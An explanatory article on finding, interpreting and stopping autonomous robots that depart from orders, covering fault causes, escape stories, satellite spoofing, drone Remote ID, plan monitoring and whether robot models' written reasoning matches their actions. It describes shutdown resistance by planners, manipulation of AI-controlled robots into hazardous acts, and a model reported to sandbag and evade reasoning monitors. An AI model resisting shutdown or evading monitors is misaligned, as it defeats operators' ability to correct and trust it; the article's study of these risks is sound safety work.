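# Tracking, recalling and stopping autonomous robots that act outside their instructions

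## What it means for a robot to act outside its instructions

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its own movements. Warehouses, armies, taxi companies and ocean scientists use these robots, and occasionally one does something nobody ordered: it leaves its area, carries on after its task should have ended, or fails to halt. The operator, the person or organisation responsible for the robot's task and entitled to change or end it, then has to find the robot, work out what it is doing, and call it back or stop it. Which of these steps will work depends on why the robot departed from its orders, and a bystander usually cannot tell why it did.

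### The parts of a patrol robot

Suppose a wheeled robot about the size of a lawnmower patrols a fenced yard at night. Electric motors turn its wheels. A low-level controller, a small computer wired to the motors, keeps each wheel at a target speed. Many times a second, it compares the measured speed with the target and raises or lowers the current to reduce the difference. The controller has no map and no record of the patrol's purpose.

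The controller gets its targets from the planner, the software that selects the robot's actions. The planner uses a map, camera and range-sensor readings, and the operator's orders to compute a route. It then divides the route into short stretches and sends the controller a speed for each wheel. The command link, here a radio channel, carries orders from the operator's console to the robot. The robot sends back telemetry giving its position, speed, battery charge and planned path. The console shows the robot as a dot moving across a map of the yard.

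Acting outside instructions has to mean more than deviating from a route. Planners often have several layers, and in one simple arrangement, a layer that avoids obstacles overrides the layer that heads for a target. A patrol robot built this way will swerve round an unexpected pallet. It leaves its planned route but still acts within its instructions, because any sensible operator would want it to swerve.

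An operator can run this robot by remote driving or by supervision. In remote driving, a person at the console commands every turn and change of speed, and the planner does little or nothing. The driver knows the robot's goal because the driver chose it, and when the radio drops out, no new movement orders arrive. In supervision, the operator specifies an outcome and the robot selects the movements. The robot can work for an hour without input from the console, which is the main reason to buy one, but the operator learns of a mistake only from telemetry, after the robot has begun to make it.

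Most machines sit somewhere between the two, and impressive performance is weak evidence of where. In 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) points out that the robot followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a human support crew behind it.

### Instruction and goal

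An instruction is what the operator has told the robot to do or not to do, including limits on place and time. For example, the operator might tell the patrol robot to check the north fence once an hour until six and to stay inside the gate. A goal is the outcome that the robot's software selects actions to bring about, which may differ from what the operator asked for. The term does not imply that the robot has wishes or feelings.

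In the oldest method, a programmer writes the goal in code. Suppose the planner scores every possible route by its travel time in seconds and picks the lowest score. A route along the inside of the fence scores 90. If someone leaves the gate open, a shortcut through the street scores 70, so the planner sends the robot into the street. The planner is working as written, but the score leaves out the operator's instruction to stay inside the gate. If the programmer adds a geofence, a boundary on the map that the robot should not cross, and adds 1,000 to the score of any route that crosses it, the street route scores 1,070 and the robot stays in the yard. With written code, an engineer can at least read how the score is calculated and find the missing term.

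A trained policy has no line of code that states its goal. It is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers define a score, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings to raise it. Suppose a robot is trained in a yard whose gate is always shut. A policy that stays in the yard and a policy that follows whatever wall is on its right would earn the same score. If someone later left the gate open, the first would stay in the yard, while the second could follow the wall out. Engineers can try to infer a policy's goal from the score and the robot's behaviour, but neither is conclusive evidence.

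The newest method replaces the planner with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Barez, who researches AI safety at Oxford, contrasts it with the factory robots of earlier decades, which repeated a fixed program inside a cage. If someone tells a model-driven robot to clean up a spill in the kitchen, it interprets the room, infers what the speaker wants and makes a plan on the spot. This removes much of the gap that the cost sum exposed, because a language model can interpret "stay inside the gate" without a programmer translating it. It also makes the goal depend on how the model interprets the instruction each time, which anyone whose words reach the model can influence.

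### Five causes of the same symptom

A tracking console may show a robot passing through the gate and moving off down the road when nobody ordered it to. At least five different things could have happened, and they call for different responses.

A robot can act outside its instructions because of a fault, with no goal behind it. For example, if a relay in the motor circuit welds shut, current reaches the wheels whatever the controller commands. The planner may be calling for a halt, in which case telemetry would show a planned path that ends in the yard while the robot's position continues beyond it. Neither new orders nor a better planner would stop the robot. The operator needs an emergency stop, a control that lets a person halt hazardous motion at once, and it has to cut the power upstream of the relay. The robot then needs a repair.

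A robot may also act outside its instructions because it is still following an old one. For example, an operator might cancel a two o'clock patrol outside the fence at a quarter to two, while the robot is behind a steel shed and out of radio range. Engineers call the link lost when the command link has been silent for longer than a set limit. Everything except the radio path is working, and the robot is doing exactly what it was last told. A US Army Shadow drone flew on after losing its link in 2017. Because no new order can reach the robot, it must already carry a rule for what to do when the link is lost, such as returning to a chosen place or halting in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without endangering anyone.

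A robot may also receive an instruction intact and still do the wrong thing. Asked to "check the gate", a planner might drive through it to inspect the far side. Or the site may change after the order is given, as when a contractor digs a trench across the route an hour later. Waymo's robotaxis have had similar trouble with closed lanes. The movement itself reveals little about such mistakes. In Barez's example, a kettle tilts and pours the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Once somebody notices the mistake, it is easy to correct, because the robot will follow a clearer instruction from the operator. Preventing a repeat takes more work, such as having the planner display its plan before acting or keeping its map of the site current.

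A robot can act outside its operator's instructions by obeying an intruder, who may have a stolen password or a way to feed text to the robot's language model. Barez and his colleagues manipulated a range of AI-controlled robots into doing hazardous things. If the patrol robot has an intruder, the operator's correction may work for only a few seconds before the intruder sends another order. The operator has to shut the intruder out and change the keys before restarting the robot, because a better map or a new relay would not remove the intruder's access.

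In the remaining case, the robot receives and understands an order to stop but keeps pursuing its goal. The link is up, the order is genuine and the motors respond, but the planner keeps selecting actions that serve the patrol. It might postpone the halt until the last checkpoint, or steer around the guard who is walking over to the switch. This is shutdown resistance, behaviour by which a system prevents, delays or ignores its own shutdown, whatever the reason. A planner will do this if it scores an unfinished patrol as worse than a disregarded order. Repeating the order does not help, because the robot has already received it, and the planner can disregard any stop that it has to carry out itself. The operator needs an independent stop path, a means of halting the robot that does not pass through the software choosing its actions. The designers then have to change what that software selects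 for. So far the evidence for this behaviour comes mainly from experiments with language models, including one experiment that involved a robot dog.

"Understood" is a vague word when applied to a machine, but a test can give it a definite meaning. The robot runs the same patrol twice from the same starting point, once with an order to halt and once without. If it behaves identically both times, the order may never have got past the radio, and it is too early to say that the robot resisted. If the order changes the robot's plan in a way that fits the order's content, for example by adding a detour around the off switch only when a shutdown is coming, then the software has processed what the order meant and acted against it. Only a robot that does this can be said to resist. A welded relay is a hardware fault, a robot out of range has received no order, and a robot that misreads its instruction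 or obeys an intruder would halt if it received a clear and genuine order.

Causes can also combine. An intruder who jams the radio creates a lost link, and a faulty sensor can give a working planner false information about the yard. Mistaking one cause for another still leads to the wrong repair. An owner who mistakes a relay fault for resistance may spend months retraining a planner that works correctly. If the planner is resisting orders but the owner blames the radio, a better antenna will only deliver more orders for the planner to disregard.

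### Gaak and Promobot

Two robots became famous for "escaping", and newspapers told both stories as though the machines had wanted to get out.

Gaak was part of Living Robots, an experiment that Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University ran before paying visitors at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, starting on 27 March 2002. The centre's description, relayed by Daath in *Learning Autonomic Robots*, gives the robots' single goal as obtaining "enough energy to survive and breed". Prey robots recharged from light, while predators, including Gaak, had to drain energy from the prey. According to *Hard wired for survival*, a magazine article on the project, neural networks steered the robots without human control, and Sharkey periodically copied parts of the most successful networks into a new generation. The robots therefore followed trained policies, with selection used in place of a training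 score.

On 19 June, Gaak was in a small makeshift paddock outside the arena. Higgens (2002), in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, reported the next day that Sharkey turned his back and returned 15 minutes later to find it gone. It had travelled down an access slope and out through the front door, and a visitor nearly drove over it at the entrance to the car park. Higgens wrote that the robot had "forced its way out" of the paddock, but a digest of that week's press, in Times Higher Education's *Businesses set to determine college courses*, says it crept along a barrier until it came to a gap. Sharkey had not seen it leave, and according to the digest he expected to need time to work out how it had done so.

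None of these accounts mentions an order to stay or to stop. The paddock was the only limit, and a fence adds no instruction to a robot's software. Moving along a surface until it ends is ordinary behaviour for a machine that searches for prey, and it would look the same in the arena. The nearest of the five causes is an arrangement overtaken by events, because people took the robot out of the setting for which they had bred it and assumed that a barrier would hold. This is an interpretation, since no analysis of Gaak's network has been published. As far as the reports go, resistance can be ruled out because Gaak had no order to resist. A later essay, published in 2016 on the University of Oxford's politics blog, says Gaak crossed the car park to the M1 motorway, but according to the 2002 digest a visitor found it before it got that far. The essay concludes that learning machines are unpredictable,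 but the episode supports a narrower conclusion, that Gaak's makers had not tested it next to a gap.

Promobot is a harder case, because the escape may never have happened. In June 2016 a white humanoid robot on wheels stood in a street in Perm, Russia, while a policeman guarded it and cars swerved past, according to The Washington Post's (2016) description of a video. The account of how it got there comes only from its manufacturer, also called Promobot. According to the company's statement, translated by Laughing Squid, engineers were testing movement without human control, one of them left the site gates open, and the robot, "not seeing any obstacle", went out, covered fifty metres and stopped when its battery died. The company said the robot was found after about 40 minutes, while The Washington Post reported that it blocked traffic for about an hour.

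Within days of the escape, BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt* listed reasons to doubt it. The robot's screen was lit in photographs taken after its battery had supposedly failed. Earlier videos showed it moving at about one mile an hour over very smooth floors, yet the way out had kerbs an inch or two high. The company had stripped the identifying data from these photographs but not from those in its earlier posts. The article conceded that none of this was proof. The company did have a motive, as it had announced plans a week before the escape to present a new model that autumn, which Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again* noted. Suspicion deepened in 2019, when Promobot posted a video of a Tesla supposedly knocking down one of its robots outside a Las Vegas trade show. IFLScience's *Selfdriving Tesla mows down and kills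 AI robot at CES tech show* linked the two episodes and added that the 2016 runaway had been broadcasting promotional messages from the roadway.

If the company's account is true, the Promobot incident is like the example of the open gate and the missing geofence. The software under test avoided collisions, and driving through an open gate doesn't cause one, so closing the gate would have been enough to keep the robot in. If the company staged the event, someone put the robot in the road on purpose, and it did not act outside its instructions.

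Neither version fits the robot described in later retellings. After reports of a second escape attempt, *When AI goes wrong* called Promobot a "persistent escape artist" and wrote of its makers' lack of control over its intentions. But a planner with the same map and goal will produce the same route again without any intention to leave. *Robot arrested in Russia?* (2016), a REINS blog post by researchers at Utrecht University, discusses another Russian story, in which police reportedly tried to handcuff a robot at a crowded gathering. The manufacturer told the press that, according to eyewitnesses, the robot "did not put up any resistance". The researchers called the story a fine example of the tendency to credit robots with far too much ability.

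## Tracking where a robot is

A visitor found Gaak by chance. With tracking, finding a robot depends less on luck. The robot, or a device fixed to it, estimates its position and sends the estimate to the operator over a communications link. The operator's console shows the wrong position if the estimate is bad, and stops updating if the link fails.

### How a robot estimates its position

Most outdoor robots start from satellite positioning, and the best-known system is the American GPS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its orbit. The receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect, but a clock error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to each of them, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to solve for the error. An ordinary receiver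 is accurate to a few metres under an open sky. It is less accurate among tall buildings, where signals bounce off walls, and it doesn't work under water, which absorbs the signals almost at once.

A robot also measures its own movement to cover the gaps. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning, and software adds these up to estimate speed and then distance. Small errors add up too, which engineers call drift. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the position error after t seconds is ½bt². If b is 0.01 m/s², the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

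Wheel odometry drifts more slowly. The robot counts the turns of its wheels and multiplies by their circumference, so the error grows with distance travelled and with every skid. A heading error of one degree puts the robot about 1.7 metres off to the side for each 100 metres it drives. Visual odometry estimates movement from how far fixed points shift between camera images. Map matching can remove the drift by comparing camera or range-sensor readings with a stored map and correcting the robot's position to fit. It works badly where the site has changed or where places look alike, such as identical rows of shelving.

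Most robots combine several of these methods and give more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose the patrol robot's wheel count puts it 40 metres along the fence, with a typical error of 4 metres, and a satellite fix puts it at 46 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. The usual rule weights each estimate by one over its squared error, here 1/16 and 1/4, so the satellite fix gets four-fifths of the total weight. The combined estimate is 44.8 metres, with a typical error of about 1.8 metres.

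This weighting also makes the robot vulnerable to interference. Satellite signals are very faint at ground level, so a cheap transmitter nearby can jam them, which the receiver usually registers as a lost fix. False satellite signals are worse, because the receiver keeps producing a position that appears valid. If an attacker shifts that position five metres north, the planner steers the robot five metres south to get back on its route. The console then shows the robot on its route even if it is outside the fence. Comparing the satellite fix with the wheel count will expose a sudden jump, but a shift of a few centimetres a second can pass for ordinary drift.

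### How the estimate reaches the operator

A direct radio link is quick and needs no other company's network, but its range is limited, and hills and buildings block it. A mobile network works only within range of its masts. A satellite link covers oceans and deserts if the antenna has a clear view of the sky, but it usually costs more and carries fewer messages. Sea water absorbs ordinary radio within metres, so underwater vehicles use sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. At a distance of three kilometres, a message and its reply take four seconds in total, and the channel carries little data.

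All of these links share a weakness if the robot's main computer writes the report. A flat main battery stops the reports, a software fault can corrupt them, and an intruder who controls the computer can report any position. A separate tracker with its own battery, antenna and satellite receiver avoids those failures, so its reports are more reliable than the robot's own. When the two disagree, the operator knows that something is wrong with at least one of them. The tracker still depends on radio, so a jammer or a steel shipping container can block both at once.

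### How fast the search area grows

When a robot stops reporting, the operator knows only its last reported position and the time since that report. After t seconds, a robot with top speed v can be anywhere within a distance vt of that position, so the area to search is πv²t², which quadruples each time t doubles.

| Time without a report | Ground robot at 1.5 m/s | Drone at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
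| 1 minute | 90 m radius, 0.025 square km | 1.8 km radius, 10 square km |
| 10 minutes | 900 m radius, 2.5 square km | 18 km radius, 1,000 square km |
| 30 minutes | 2.7 km radius, 23 square km | 54 km radius, 9,200 square km |

These upper limits assume that the robot keeps going at full speed and meets no obstacle. Walls, battery life and a known heading all shrink them. If the operator knows the drone stayed within 15 degrees either side of its course, the ten-minute search covers a twelfth of the circle, or about 85 square kilometres. Any error in the last position adds to the radius, and wind can carry a drone faster over the ground than its rated airspeed. The US Army's runaway Shadow drone was missing for ten days.

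### Remote ID for drones

Aviation regulators have tried to let people other than the operator trace small drones. Under a scheme called Remote ID, a drone broadcasts its identity and position as it flies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls Remote ID a digital licence plate.

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a field study by FAA-funded universities, describes how the American version works. At least once a second, the drone sends an identifier, its position, altitude and velocity, the time, and the position of the control station. Drones with built-in equipment also send an emergency status. The drone's stated position must be accurate to within 100 feet. The signal is Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a suitable phone can pick it up. Only the FAA can match the identifier to a registered owner, and it may share the match with authorised police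 and security staff. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which reports the take-off point instead of the control station. The FAA notes that an owner may swap one module freely between aircraft, so the broadcast does not always identify the machine. Drones with no broadcast equipment may fly only inside approved sites, of which there were 2,655 at the end of 2025.

European drones broadcast much the same data, plus the operator's registration number, according to the rule text published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Since 1 January 2024, this requirement has applied to drones in five of the EU's product classes and to all flights in its "specific" category, which covers riskier operations. Member states may exempt particular zones, according to Transport Malta's *Remote Identification*. A larger difference is that in European zones with a digital traffic service,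 known as U-space, a drone must also report through a network (Di Rubbo, 2020, *Remote identification*). The FAA proposed a network requirement too, but dropped it after public opposition, citing technical and practical difficulties.

That choice limits what the American system can do for an operator who has lost a drone. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the sensors for the ASSURE study, estimates that they pick up a broadcast from about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) away in towns and 7 nautical miles (13 km) in open country. A drone flying straight away from the sensor at 30 m/s would be out of range in about three minutes in a town and seven in open country. After that, somebody else's receiver has to pick up the broadcast, and the ASSURE researchers found no consolidated network of receivers in the United States.

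### Compliance and use

By April 2025, half of the 415,095 US commercial registrations and 31% of the 456,169 recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to figures the FAA gave the ASSURE team. These shares only approximate compliance rates, because some owners fly only at approved sites, others may have stopped flying, and a listed transmitter may not be working. A rougher count by Rupprecht Law, a US law practice, found that 62% of 7,459 registered drones from four makers had serial numbers matching no declaration of built-in Remote ID. That figure is best treated as a hint, since a wrongly entered serial number would also count as a mismatch.

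Receivers cannot settle the matter, because they detect only the drones that broadcast, but they do show how those drones fly. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* summarises the first year of a follow-up study, which ran from November 2024 to December 2025 and found mostly short, low and slow flights. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that almost 93% of operations stayed within half a nautical mile of the operator, and only 0.1% exceeded 50 miles an hour (22 m/s). Few lost drones would therefore get near the 18-kilometre radius in the table. The same study found that 58% of operations were above the altitude limits on the FAA's maps for flights near airports, though some of those pilots may have held a separate authorisation.

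For a long time the police made little use of the broadcasts. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that state, local and tribal forces knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. According to GAO's later status notes, by January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up registration details, and in March it demonstrated police access at a public safety conference. GAO still listed two items as open, a separate police application from the Department of Homeland Security that was due in August 2025 and a plan for live data over a network. The FAA expects a forthcoming rule on long-distance flights to provide the live data.

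In June 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported on an EASA draft that would lower the weight threshold for compulsory registration and training from 250 grams to 100. The draft would also extend Remote ID to nearly every camera drone in Europe.

Neither system guarantees that a broadcast is true. The American rules don't require messages to be authenticated, as *TBRD* (2025) points out, and the European standard makes digital signatures optional, according to the summary on GlobalSpec. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can report a drone that doesn't exist or give a false position for a real one. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that this could cause collisions, because small drones without sensors of their own may rely on the broadcasts to avoid each other. *TBRD* proposes a protocol for authenticating each message. This would show who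 sent a position, but a drone misled by false satellite signals would still sign the wrong position.

A receiver can also check a drone's reported position against the strength of its radio signal. In open air, signal power falls with the square of distance, so a strong signal from a drone that reports a distant position is suspicious. One receiver cannot tell a weak transmitter nearby from a strong one far away, but two receivers can compare their readings, since the ratio depends on the distances and not on the transmitter's power. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) addresses the problem of unknown transmit power.

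### The privacy objection

The Remote ID message that a drone broadcasts includes the position of its control station, so a stranger with a phone can walk up to the pilot. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes a trade-off in which broadcasting more information makes the message more useful to others nearby but also exposes the operator more. The survey concludes that current rules include no standard way to protect privacy.

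The FAA replies that members of the public cannot put a name to a broadcast, because it carries a serial number or a temporary session ID and they cannot see the register that links this to a person. The agency also argues that police and the public need to know where a drone and its controls are to deal with unsafe flights. This addresses the worry about names better than the worry about places, since a session ID hides the pilot's identity but not their location. Broadcast data can also be shared beyond the local area. FLYING's *Could a Community Drone Detection Network Bolster Airspace Safety?* describes a scheme in which the company SkySafe gives volunteers sensors for their roofs and balconies, then pools the data centrally. Such a network could help find a lost drone, but it could also build up a record of where a pilot flies.

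### Stolen farm machines and a lost submarine

In 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol and sent machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister for CNN, attributes this account to a Ukrainian businessman, whom DW describes as unnamed. The troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. The machines' GPS equipment allowed someone to track them as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt, according to a CNN passage quoted in the trade magazine Farm Equipment. Farm Equipment credits the dealer with locking the machines, but The Drive noted that the reports did not identify who had done it.

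The machines had not malfunctioned, and if the account is right, they could both determine their position by satellite and report it. Knowing where they were did not bring them back. The lock limited the harm, but it needed a channel that could carry commands to the machines. If the thieves had removed the antennas in Melitopol, tracking would probably have stopped there and the lock command might never have arrived.

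Ran, a seven-metre underwater vehicle belonging to the University of Gothenburg, had neither advantage. In 2022 it spent 27 days surveying beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica and covered more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. When it went back in early 2024, the ice was 200 to 500 metres thick and the ship had no continuous contact with the vehicle, so the team programmed each route in advance and relied on Ran's navigation to return it to open water. On the last planned dive it did not appear at the meeting point. The university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes a search with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, which found nothing. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, said the team did not even know which area to search.

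She told the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration that Ran was very likely still deep under the Dotson shelf, a guess based on its planned route. The cause of the loss remains unknown, but the team suspects that the vehicle ran into trouble and that something then kept it from getting out. A satellite tracker would have been useless under the ice, and aircraft could have spotted Ran only if it had surfaced. The replacement, due in the winter of 2026/2027, will have better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies", according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. Both improvements work on board, without a communications link.

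### What a position does not tell

A robot's location doesn't show who is controlling it. A tracker on a combine harvester in Zakhan Yurt reports the same location whether a thief or a lawful buyer is driving. Remote ID also gives the location of a drone's control station, but it doesn't name the person at the controls, and an intruder may be sending commands from somewhere else.

An operator can predict the next few seconds of a robot's movement from its position and speed. To predict further ahead, the operator needs to know the robot's plan. A patrol robot approaching an open gate at 1.5 m/s, for example, could turn along the fence or continue into the street, and its track up to that point would be the same in either case.

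A steady stream of positions also doesn't show that the robot will obey orders. Remote ID only transmits from the robot, so nobody can send an order through it, and a robot with a working transmitter may have a broken receiver. An operator can only find out by sending a harmless order, such as a change of speed, and checking whether the telemetry changes to match. Even if it does, the robot may not obey an order to stop.

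## Telling what a robot is trying to do

When a patrol robot approaches an open gate, its operator wants to know its intent, which can mean three things. The robot's software may report a plan, which is the route or region of space the robot will use. An observer may infer a goal from the robot's movements alone. If a language model does the planning, it may also write down reasons for its next action. Any of these can mislead. A jammed wheel can prevent the robot from following its reported route, an observer can mistake a detour for an escape, and a model can write that it will brake but then accelerate.

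### Declared plans

The patrol robot includes its planned path in its telemetry, so only its operator sees the path. Drone traffic systems share plans more widely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires operators in Europe's U-space zones to request authorisation before every flight. A service provider accepts the request only if the flight doesn't overlap another notified flight in both space and time, so two drones can use the same street at different hours. Providers process requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. When a provider accepts a request, it states how far the drone may deviate from its authorisation.

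A conformance monitoring service then compares the flight with the authorisation. If the drone exceeds its permitted deviation, the service alerts the operator. The provider also alerts other operators nearby, other providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic units, so other aircraft can keep clear even if the operator has lost control. Flight authorisation is compulsory throughout U-space, but each member state decides whether to require conformance monitoring.

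A technical standard from ASTM has drone services exchange similar plans, called operational intents. Its main rule, quoted in the NASA study *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024), is that a drone must be inside its declared volume for at least 95% of its flight time. A drone could therefore spend 90 seconds of a half-hour flight outside its volume, long enough to cover 2.7 kilometres at 30 m/s. The rule doesn't limit how far outside the drone may go. To calculate a collision risk, the NASA team had to assume that positions follow a bell curve, and it concluded that services should leave buffers between volumes. After a field test of the standard, the FAA's *UFT Final Report* listed aggregate conformance monitoring among the parts that still needed work. ASTM has started revising the standard to address gaps that demonstrations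 exposed.

A timed plan gives a position for each moment, so a monitor can measure how far the robot is from its planned position, both to the side and along the route. Suppose the patrol robot reports once a second and the monitor allows it 5 metres to the side. One report beyond that could be a poor satellite fix, so the monitor sounds the alarm only after three in a row. If the robot leaves its declared route and drives straight out through the gate at 1.5 m/s, it will be 6 metres off after four seconds, 7.5 after five and 9 after six, when the alarm sounds. A tighter limit would sound the alarm sooner but would also cause more false alarms from position errors.

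A robot can follow its plan and still disobey its operator. If the planner picks the shortcut through the street and declares it, the robot will match its plan even as it leaves the geofence. The monitor therefore also has to compare the plan with the instruction, for example by checking whether the route crosses the geofence, and it can do this before the robot moves. The two comparisons together help to narrow down the cause. A robot that departs from a good plan probably has a fault in its motors or sensors, whereas one that follows a bad plan has more likely misread its instruction or is obeying an intruder.

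### Inferred goals

Some robots declare nothing, and an operator may doubt what others declare. The operator can still start with a list of possible goals and update the probability of each as the robot moves. Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(goal | step) = P(step | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(step)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability that the robot has that goal, as estimated before the step. P(step | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a robot with that goal would take that step. P(step) is the total probability of the step, summed over all the goals on the list.

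Suppose the patrol robot usually heads for its charger at this hour, so the operator gives "going to the charger" a prior of 0.9 and "going to the exit" 0.1. The robot then takes a step that has a likelihood of 0.2 under the charger hypothesis and 0.8 under the exit hypothesis. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the charger and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the exit, so the probability of the exit is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or 0.31. After a second such step it is 0.64, and after a third 0.88. Each step multiplies the odds of the exit by four, so a few consistent steps can outweigh even a strong prior.

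The likelihoods are usually calculated by assuming that the robot moves efficiently, so a step that lengthens the trip to the charger is unlikely for a robot going there. This assumption can fail when a robot swerves round a pallet. The robot may take two steps towards the exit for that single reason, and counting them as separate evidence gives the exit a probability of 0.64 when 0.31 would be closer. The rule also divides all the probability among the listed goals, so a robot rolling downhill with failed brakes will appear to have one of them unless the operator has included "fault, no goal" as a hypothesis. While the routes to the charger and the exit coincide, each step is equally likely under both goals, so the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

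Research on legible motion looks for ways a robot can move so that observers recognize its goal sooner, even if the movements take longer. A patrol robot bound for the charger might turn away from the gate well before it needs to, so that its path is much more likely if it is heading for the charger than if it is heading for the gate. This helps only if the robot's planner selects such movements, so it is more useful for preventing misunderstandings than for catching a robot that is resisting its operator.

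### Stated reasons

Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Several of these models write a few sentences about the scene and the next step before they act. If the text predicts the movement, an operator could read it and intervene before the robot moves.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested two such models in simulation and got very different results. The text written by Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, affected how it drove. In one scene the model was turning left at a yellow arrow, but wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight on was green. When the researchers substituted a correct sentence, the car slowed towards a stop. They also built a monitor that flags reasoning likely to be mistaken and steers the model towards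 better wording. In a test of 300 difficult scenes, the monitor cut the share that had a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%.

The actions of DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, matched its reasoning text much less closely. In 81% of its reasoning passages, the text included a plan to grasp or release something. The gripper moved in the planned direction in 9.0% of these cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, it moved no more than 2 mm. Some of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, since each passage covers only ten short steps and the arm may not have reached the object yet. The reversals are harder to explain this way. When the plan was to release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

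Yet the same model does respond to its written reasoning in some settings. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong object, such as "turn on the cream cheese box" when the task was to turn on the stove. They then supplied the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction, which recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Corrupting only the reasoning, with the instruction left correct, lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. By contrast, when Karnik and colleagues replaced the reasoning with gibberish, the arm succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes, compared with 86% with its own reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

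These results are compatible. Trinh and colleagues chose ten tasks set in a single scene, where only words indicate which task to do. Damaging the text did the most harm there. When the camera image shows which task to do, the model can largely ignore what it has written. *ARC* (2026) found a similar pattern in another robot model, where the part that generates movement paid close attention to the image but little to the written reasoning. Training on text that tied each action to its cause and effect increased attention to the reasoning. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes commercial robots in which a large model interprets the request and a smaller one executes it. In a preliminary investigation, such robots sometimes moved when the user had asked for no movement.

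A model's text can improve its performance without revealing how it chose an action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate properties in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* and call the second faithfulness. They used a Gemini model to judge how often a driving planner's text agreed with its planned path in about 20,000 German scenes. The table shows the results for three kinds of training.

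| Training | Stated manoeuvre matches path | Stated justification matches path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Extra reward for an accurate path | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Extra reward for accuracy and consistency | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Rewarding consistency made the predicted path slightly less accurate. When the researchers edited unfamiliar hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes, even the most consistent planner produced both appropriate reasoning and an appropriate path in only 7.6% of cases. They also caution that agreement between the two doesn't prove the reasoning is faithful, because a model can compute its action in another way and still write a matching explanation.

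An engineer can test a robot's written plan against a prediction of where its movements would lead. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model generates ten possible movement sequences for each step of its written plan. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence, and a second model looks for one whose outcome matches the plan. When the camera viewpoint and background were changed, this method completed only 45% of tasks, though that was the best result of the four methods compared. On a real robot, it would also need a model of the surroundings good enough to predict the outcomes.

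The reasons a robot gives can also leave out what an operator most needs to know. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven leading language models on harmful requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on a real robot. In the 174 real burner trials where the models complied, none of the transcripts mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, so a monitor searching them for those hazards would have found nothing.

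A capable model might also hide its reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. The tests did not involve robots, but Sun and colleagues used Astra to control a robot arm, so the problem could affect robots too. It also means that the reasons models write for refusing to stop are weaker evidence of why they refused.

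### Why an alarm should usually prompt a check

A monitor could raise an alarm when a path leaves its plan, when the probability of the exit passes some threshold, or when a model writes that it will leave the yard. Even an accurate alarm will mostly be wrong if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 goes outside instructions, and an alarm catches 95% of those tasks but misfires on 2% of the rest. Over 100,000 tasks, the counts are:

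| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside instructions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Within instructions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

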